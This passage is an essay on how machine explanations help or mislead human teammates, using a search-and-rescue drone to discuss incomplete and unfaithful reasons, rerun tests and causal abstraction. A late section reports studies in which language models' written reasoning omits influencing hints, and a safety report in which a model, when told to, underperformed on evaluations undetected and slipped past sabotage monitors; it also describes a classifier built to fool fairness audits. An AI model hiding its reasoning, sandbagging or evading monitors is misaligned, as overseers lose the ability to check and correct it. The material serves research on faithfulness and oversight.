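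Expertise seems to reduce the value of explanations, though the direct evidence is thin. Paleja and colleagues suggest that their experts already had a fairly accurate idea of how a cooperative robot would behave, so reading about it hindered them more than it helped. The second convoy experiment is consistent with this. Its participants weren't experts, but they could see more of the situation, and they too gained little from the agent's reasons. The value of an explanation may depend on how much the partner already knows, whether from long practice or a good map. A display that partners could reduce to a short phrase or turn off would suit both new and experienced partners better than a fixed one.

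It is harder to judge when a machine should explain itself. Information before an action helped the vehicle operators, but they were also given the power to refuse the action, so the information may not account for all of the benefit. People have less attention to spare during an action, and the most useful information at that point in these experiments was a phrase they could take in at a glance. None of the six tasks tested explanations given afterwards, although operators have the most time to study causes in a review after a mission. To test such explanations, researchers would have to bring people back for another mission and see whether they worked better with the machine than people who had no review.

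### The missing experiment

These studies of shared tasks also did not make the comparison suggested earlier for testing advice, between giving a cause, an intention, both and neither. A simulated search could test this. The drone could spot a missing walker but not reach him, and the person would direct a ground team that could reach him but searched slowly. Researchers would first have to confirm that pairs who coordinated found more walkers than pairs who worked separately, to avoid the problem with Le Guillou and colleagues' kitchen task.

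Every participant would see the same map, with the drone's position and charge, and would have the same power to overrule it. Only the messages would differ. If a failing battery cell forced the drone to turn back, the four groups would see:

| Group | Message |
|---|---|
| No explanation | None |
| Cause | "A battery cell is failing." |
| Intention | "Returning to base, then searching sector 4." |
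| Both | "A battery cell is failing. Returning to base, then searching sector 4." |

This design lets researchers use all the participants to answer each question. To measure the effect of causes, they would compare the two groups given a cause with the two that weren't, and they would do the same for intentions. They could also see whether a cause helps more when it is given with an intention. The combined message takes about five seconds to say at an ordinary pace, compared with two for the cause alone. If it did worse than the shorter messages, the researchers would need another study to test whether its length was the reason.

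The main measures would be how many walkers the team found, how long that took, and how much time the ground team spent waiting or searching areas the drone had already covered. Trust and satisfaction would be worth recording, but the kitchen and Minecraft experiments show that they can rise without any improvement in the team's performance.

A separate score would measure recovery after a failure. After the battery fault, researchers would record how long the team took to regain its earlier search rate and whether the person relaunched the drone on the same battery. Someone who had read only "Returning to base, then searching sector 4" might recharge the battery and lose the drone on the next flight. This failure favours causal explanations, so the experiment would also need one that favours stated intentions. For example, a blocked landing pad might force the drone to divert to a clearing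 where the ground team was working. Anyone could see the blocked pad on the map, but only a stated intention would warn the team to clear the area in time.

Those who favour causal explanations should expect them to prevent the repeated battery failure and help people handle new faults. Those who favour statements of intention should expect less waiting and fewer clashes during the search. Sceptics should expect small differences between the groups, because everyone has a good map, and even smaller differences among people who have trained with the drone. Testing that last prediction would require trained operators as well as newcomers. Researchers could also run the search at two speeds while leaving everyone's veto in place, to separate the effects of speed and veto power, which the earlier experiments mixed.

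The experiment would need many more people than most earlier ones. He and colleagues calculated that they needed 244 participants in four groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a moderate effect, after correcting for several comparisons. Detecting an effect half that size would take about four times as many, or nearly 1,000. To keep the drone believable as a reliable partner, researchers should probably show each participant the two failures only once, in random order, during an otherwise normal search.

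## What an imperfect explanation is worth

In the simulated search proposed above, every message would be true because the researchers would have planted the faults. A drone on a real search may misidentify the cause of its return, or give one cause and omit another, and its human partner usually has to act before anyone can check. The value of the drone's explanations to that partner depends on how often they are faulty and in what way.

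### Four kinds of fault

Suppose the drone turns back without searching sector 4 and gives its partner a reason. The reason could be faulty in any of these ways:

| Fault | What the drone reports | What happened | What she might do as a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | "The headwind" | The headwind and a low battery together left too little charge | Wait for the wind to drop, when a fresh battery would restart the search at once |
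| Too coarse | "Not enough power" | The same | Send another drone with the same charge into the same wind |
| Wrong about the world | "The headwind" | The air was still, but a faulty sensor reported wind | Keep the other drones on the ground for nothing |
| Unfaithful | "The headwind" | There was a headwind, but the drone turned back because a battery cell was failing | Relaunch it on the same battery when the wind drops |

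The message is the same in three of the four cases, so she can't tell from the wording whether there is a fault, or which one. A single message can also have several faults. A drone that relied on a badly learned causal graph, such as the one with an arrow from low altitude to engine failure, could report its calculation accurately and still be wrong about the world.

### Leaving things out

Any explanation short enough to use leaves out some causes. Even in the small model, the drone's return had four causes, and in a real flight it would have many more, including how the battery was made. *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding* (Baron, 2023) distinguishes partial from full causal understanding. Partial understanding requires a person to identify at least one cause correctly, while full understanding requires her to identify all of them and add no false ones. A partner with partial understanding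 still knows something true that she can use.

Listing every available feature wouldn't help a human partner much. One example of a bad explanation in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) does this, although most of the features made no difference to the decision.

A less precise explanation can be more useful. In the small model, the drone turns back in a headwind whenever its charge is below 50 per cent. If it reports "I was below 50 per cent", its partner knows how much charge the next drone needs. She would have to guess whether 46 per cent was enough if the drone reported only "I was at 45 per cent".

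An incomplete explanation becomes a serious problem when it omits the cause the human partner needs to know about. Baron examines this problem in counterfactual explanations, which programs usually produce by searching for the smallest change to the inputs that would have changed the output. In one example, a bank's program rejects a woman's loan application, and the search finds that the program would have approved it if she had 4,000 more in income or savings. Baron argues that such explanations always identify a genuine cause of the output, or a group of inputs that jointly caused it, because changing those inputs changes the output. But they may miss other causes. If two different changes would each have reversed the decision, the search may return only the smaller one.

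A dishonest company could exploit this. Another applicant, Alex, suspects that the program rejected him because of his race. The bank could define "smallest" so that any change of race counts as larger than any change in income or debt. Its explanations would then all be true, and none would mention race. Engineers could accidentally create a similar problem in a drone. If they treated a failing battery cell as a larger change than a drop in the wind, the drone would keep citing the wind whenever both mattered.

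Baron proposes giving people two lists, one of every cause and one of changes they could realistically make. The full list may take too much computation, since 20 inputs can form more than a million groups, and Baron acknowledges that somebody would have to show the calculation is feasible. The partner in the field mainly needs the list of realistic changes, while an investigator who suspects the designers neglected the battery needs something much closer to the full list.

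### The world and the machine

In *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning*, Watson (2022) asks what explanations should be faithful to. In Watson's example, a program diagnoses a patient called Jack with a rare disease, although he has no symptoms. Suppose his doctor lowers the heart rate in his record, changes nothing else, and finds that the program no longer gives the diagnosis. She has learned that heart rate influenced the program, but not that it contributes to the disease, because a high heart rate might merely accompany whatever causes the illness. She should study the program if she suspects it of discrimination, but if she trusts it and hopes to learn about the disease, she needs methods that account for how heart rate and the rest of Jack's body affect one another.

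When the drone gives "the headwind" as its reason for turning back, its partner assumes that there is a headwind and that the drone turned back because of it. She usually wants to know both. She can check for wind by looking at the trees, but she can't tell from the hillside which of its readings the drone acted on.

This is why an unfaithful explanation is the most dangerous of the four. If the drone faithfully reports a faulty wind reading, she can easily catch the error in still air. But if it turns back because of a failing cell and gives a real headwind as the reason, everything she can see agrees with the message, and checking it makes her more confident in a false explanation.

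A false statement about the world, such as a drone reporting a ball as a walker, can do more harm on a given day than an unfaithful explanation of the machine's reasoning. But the rescue team discovers the mistake when it arrives, while an unfaithful explanation could go unnoticed for months. Unfaithful explanations also make the machine's other faults harder to find, because people use explanations to look for them.

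### What faulty explanations do to people

Most experiments on this question have compared correct explanations with plainly wrong ones. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead varied the degree of error. They showed 200 people a series of wavy lines that a simulated AI had sorted into classes A and B. Lines in class A contained a particular peak and lines in class B a particular valley, but random wiggles of similar size made these features hard to spot. A coloured band marked the stretch of line that had decided the class.

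For one group, the band covered exactly the right stretch. For the others, the researchers moved it sideways to overlap that stretch by 85, 70 or 55 per cent. Everyone practised on 20 lines with feedback and then predicted the AI's answers for 20 new ones. Guessing would get 10 right.

| Overlap with the right stretch | Average correct predictions out of 20 |
|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 13.8 |
| 85 per cent | 12.5 |
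| 70 per cent | 10.9 |
| 55 per cent | 10.5 |

At 70 per cent overlap, people did little better than guessing, and making the explanations even worse had no clear further effect. The difference between 100 and 85 per cent could be due to chance. Even among the 51 people who saw perfect explanations, only 14 could describe the pattern the AI used.

A drone's explanations would not necessarily become useless at 70 per cent. The coloured band was wrong by the same amount every time, whereas a drone's reasons would probably be right on most flights and completely wrong on others. The participants also had only the band to guide them, while a drone's partner knows something about wind and batteries. A more worrying result for teams is that participants' ratings of the explanations matched their success at predicting the AI only in the group given fully correct explanations. A partner who receives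 faulty explanations may therefore be unable to tell that they aren't helping.

Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, studied explanations that did not fit the AI's answer. They asked 136 people, most of whom knew something about birds, to identify 12 birds, first alone and then with an AI's answer and explanation. The AI identified six of the 12 correctly. Some participants read a description of the bird's features, and others saw three pictures of supposedly similar birds. The researchers counted the pictures as an incorrect explanation if two of the three showed a species other than the one the AI had named.

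People whose own answer was wrong switched to the AI's right one more often when its explanation was correct, so a bad explanation can make people less likely to follow good advice. This effect was larger among the less expert. With the AI's help, the 83 experts did better than they had alone and better than the AI. The 53 others improved a great deal but scored only 46 per cent with descriptions and 43 per cent with pictures, below the AI's 50 per cent. The findings about wrong advice are hard to interpret because, for explanations by pictures, the reported statistics and the accompanying text contradict each other.

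Morrison and colleagues also varied how confident the explanations sounded, but adding "definitely" or "might be" made no significant difference to whom people relied on. A drone that added "possibly" to its doubtful reasons might therefore not make its partner more careful.

In the bird experiment, an attentive person could see that the pictures didn't match the answer. An unfaithful explanation can match the decision, so it would probably be harder to detect. The damage may also outlast the task. According to Baer and colleagues, a related study led by Spitzer found that people who received incorrect explanations while identifying architectural styles also did worse on their own afterwards. A partner who keeps hearing the wrong cause could take false beliefs about batteries to her next team.

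Eiband and colleagues found that empty explanations could produce about as much trust as real ones (*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, 2019). The empty explanations had the form of a reason but told people nothing, rather like "I turned back because a return was necessary".

Asking the partner whether she understands the drone won't reveal the problem, because people overestimate their understanding. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and locks. Their ratings fell after they tried to write out how each device works, and again after they tried to answer a practical question, such as how to pick a lock. Cadario and colleagues (2021) found that trying to explain how an AI recognises a possible skin cancer corrected people's overconfidence less than trying to explain how a doctor does it. An instructor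 would learn more by asking the drone's partner to predict sample flights, and could then tell her which predictions were wrong.

### Do people meet the same standard?

People also give false reasons for their choices. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of several identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers tended to pick the pair on the far right, but they explained their choice by the quality of the stockings and denied that the position had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often can't observe the causes of their own choices, and offer plausible causes instead.

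Zerilli and colleagues (2019) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that people who demand more transparency from machines than from human decision-makers may be applying a double standard. Applied to a search team, the argument is that it seems unfair to reject a drone because its stated reasons are sometimes unfaithful, when nobody asks a rescuer to prove that she acted for the reason she gave and the team works well anyway.

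But a rescuer's colleagues share her psychology. If she says she turned back because the light was poor, they may suspect that she was tired or frightened, because they know what it's like to be on a hillside at dusk. They can usually guess the real cause when the reason she gives is false. If a drone gives a false reason, the real cause could be something no person would think of, such as the colour of the landing pad.

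Colleagues also have a track record with one another, and a machine's record can sometimes be as useful as a person's. A fleet of identical drones can fly more missions in a month than a rescuer goes on in her career, and each drone's missions add to what people know about the others. But a software update can make much of this record out of date overnight. A shared fault also affects the whole fleet, whereas one rescuer's self-deception affects only her own team.

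Sanctions also give people, but not drones, a reason to be careful when they explain their actions. A rescuer who lies about why she left a sector may lose her job and her friends' respect. A drone's maker can face penalties, but only if somebody discovers that the drone's explanations are false.

The comparison may also be wrong to assume that human teams succeed because their members rely on one another's reasons. They may rely more on one another's commitments. A rescuer who says she's going down to fetch a battery may really be going because she's cold, but the others can still plan around what she said as long as she comes back with the battery. If that is how human teams cope with false reasons, their success gives stronger support to machines that announce their plans and keep to them than to machines that offer doubtful accounts of why they chose those plans.

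The best reason to hold machines to a stricter standard than people is that machines can meet one. Nisbett and Wilson couldn't erase a shopper's memory, rearrange the stockings and let her choose again, but engineers can do almost exactly that with a drone. Watson notes that people can observe a program's counterfactuals directly if it stays the same between runs, always gives the same output for the same input, and takes few resources to query. The stricter standard is no more unfair than expecting a speedometer to be more accurate than a passenger's guess because we can calibrate it.

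### Changing the stated cause

The basic test of faithfulness is the rerun described earlier, in which engineers change only the stated cause. They should also try changing causes the machine did not mention. If the drone cited the headwind but the engineers suspect a failing battery cell, they rerun the decision once in still air and once with a healthy cell.

| In still air | With a healthy cell | What it suggests |
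|---|---|---|
| Flies on | Turns back | The headwind made the difference, so the reason is faithful |
| Flies on | Flies on | Both causes were necessary, so the reason is incomplete |
| Turns back | Flies on | The cell made the difference, so the reason is unfaithful |
| Turns back | Turns back | Either cause was enough, or something else was responsible |

In the last case, they should change both at once. If the drone then flies on, either cause alone would have made it turn back. If it still turns back, they need to look for another cause.

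When we alter a system's inputs to study its behaviour, the altered inputs have to make sense together, whether they are a drone's sensor readings or a language model's text. Watson cites Hooker and Mentch's warning about methods that shuffle one input at a time. If a program's inputs include sex and pregnancy, shuffling one of them will produce records of pregnant men, and the program's odd behaviour on those records is little evidence of how it treats real people.

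Some messages give weights, such as "headwind 0.3", which many programs obtain by fitting a straight line to the machine's behaviour near the case in question. Where that behaviour curves sharply, the same factor can receive a positive, negative or zero weight depending on how wide an area the program uses. Watson complains that the most popular methods don't show users how wide the area was or how well the line fitted.

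Watson mainly demands severe tests, an idea from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. Passing a test supports a claim only if the claim would probably have failed the test had it been false. Suppose the wind causes 90 of the drone's next 100 early returns and failing cells cause the other 10. A drone that always reports "the headwind" would give the right cause 90 times, even though its message had no connection with how it decided. To expose this, engineers could stage 50 returns caused only by wind and 50 caused only by a failing cell, then score the two groups separately. The drone would be right about all of the wind returns and none of the cell returns.

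Someone other than the maker should run these tests. Watson describes a classifier, built by Slack and colleagues, that discriminated by race but still passed fairness audits that used two of the most popular explanation methods. A company could try the same method to hide a fault in its drones.

### When a language model writes its own reasons

Researchers often test a language model's explanations by adding something to the prompt that could influence its answer, then checking whether the explanation mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and their step-by-step reasoning supported that answer without mentioning the pattern.

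Those models are long out of date. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested later ones, which had learned to work through a problem in writing before answering. The researchers slipped hints into the questions. In most cases where a hint changed the answer, the written reasoning did not mention the hint. Tests like this can detect only the hidden causes that researchers think to plant, so a good score would not prove that a model's written reasoning is faithful in general.

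A related property is monitorability, which is how easily a person or another program can detect misbehaviour by reading the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought. It differs from faithfulness because reasoning can leave out much of what produced an answer and still reveal that the model is planning something forbidden, although a monitor can't learn much if the important parts are missing.

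OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, states that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

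OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which people told the model to evade its monitors. It found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and its other evaluations suggest that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. The results show that a more capable model is not necessarily easier to check by reading what it writes, but they don't show that Astra usually misreports its reasons. OpenAI says that auditors will need methods beyond the chain of thought.

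Changes in design could make this harder. According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly, so a model can do more of its work without writing anything down. The experts who spoke to Fortune worried more about other companies taking the technique further, and eventually building models whose reasoning nobody can read, than about Astra itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard.

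This makes replaying decisions more important for a drone directed by a language model. If the model writes "returning because of the headwind", engineers should test that as a hypothesis about its decision, as they would test a hypothesis from any other source.

### Looking inside the network

Reruns show which inputs mattered, but some explanations refer to a step inside the machine. "I estimated that I could not get home" implies that the drone made an estimate and acted on it. Engineers can check such a claim with causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a simple causal model matches what happens inside a neural network.

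Stanford AI Lab explains the method with a network that adds three numbers. The story to test is that the network first adds the first two numbers and then adds the third. The test works as follows:

1. Give the network 1, 3 and 5. It answers 9, and according to the story its intermediate sum is 4.
2. Give it 4, 5 and 6. It answers 15, and the intermediate sum should be 9.
3. Run the first problem again, but copy in the value from the second problem at the place in the network that supposedly holds the intermediate sum.
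4. If the story is right, the network now adds 9 and 5 and answers 14.

An answer of 14 is one piece of evidence. If the swap gives the predicted answer for every pair of problems, that part of the network plays the role described in the story.

The same test would work on a drone with a neural network that decides when to return. Suppose engineers think a group of units holds the drone's estimate of the charge it needs to get home, which in the small model is 35 points in a headwind and 20 in still air. They record those units on a windy flight that ended early and copy the values into a still-air flight with 45 per cent charge, on which the drone would normally search sector 4. If the engineers are right, the drone now compares 30 remaining points with an estimate of 35 and turns back.

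That result would also occur if the units held a finished decision to turn back. The engineers can test this by copying the same values into a still-air flight with 55 per cent charge. The drone will carry on if it compares 40 remaining points with an estimate of 35, but turn back if it has received a finished decision.

The main difficulty is knowing where to look. In a large network, any unit or combination of units might hold the estimate, and Stanford AI Lab describes the number of possibilities as astronomically large. Researchers can use other tools to find likely places, but if they miss the right one, they may wrongly conclude that the story is false. Or they can train the network from the start to keep a particular quantity in a particular place. The effort is worthwhile because ordinary tests can fail to reveal a false story. Some networks give perfect answers but still fail when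 researchers swap their internal values, so they must reach those answers differently from how the story describes.

### How often does an explanation have to be faithful?

Suppose, as an invented example, that the drone makes 100 early returns, 80 of them right and 20 mistaken. With a faithful explanation, the partner catches 70 per cent of the mistakes and wrongly overrules 5 per cent of the correct returns. With an unfaithful one, these figures are 10 and 25 per cent. She might hear that the drone is returning because of a light breeze, think this is a silly reason, and order it on when the real reason is a failing battery. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* likewise warns that unfaithful explanations can make people distrust good outputs.

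| | All explanations faithful | All explanations unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes she catches (of 20) | 14 | 2 |
| Correct returns she accepts (of 80) | 76 | 60 |
| Right decisions (of 100) | 90 | 62 |

If she ignored the explanations and accepted every return, she would be right 80 times. Let f be the share of explanations that are faithful. Explanations then do better than blind acceptance if

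90f + 62(1 − f) > 80

which requires f to be above 18/28, or about 64 per cent.

Blind acceptance may be too weak a baseline. An experienced partner with a good map might catch half the mistakes without any explanation and overrule only 5 per cent of the correct returns. She would be right 86 times, so explanations would have to be faithful about 86 per cent of the time to help her.

The threshold also depends on which mistakes do more harm. With faithful explanations, the partner prevents 14 needless returns but wrongly overrules 4 sound ones. If a wrong overruling is more than 3.5 times as bad as a needless return, perhaps because it can destroy the drone, even perfectly faithful explanations leave her worse off than blind acceptance. But if someone may be dying in sector 4, a needless return could be five times as bad as a wrong overruling. Explanations would then be worth having even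 if only about 13 per cent of them were faithful.

All these figures assume, perhaps optimistically, that explanations are as likely to be faithful when the drone is wrong as when it is right. Suppose the explanations are faithful for all 80 correct returns and unfaithful for all 20 mistakes, as they might be if the drone always cited the wind but all its mistakes came from misleading battery readings. The overall faithfulness rate would be 80 per cent, well above the threshold, but the partner would accept 76 correct returns and catch only 2 mistakes. That makes 78 right decisions, fewer than if she had ignored the explanations. A regulator who sets a pass mark should therefore require testers to report faithfulness separately for the machine's mistakes.

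The partner would make better decisions if she knew which explanations engineers or their software had checked. If half of the explanations are faithful and she can't tell which, she makes 76 right decisions. If the drone marks the faithful ones, she can make 85 right decisions by using those and accepting the return whenever there is no mark.
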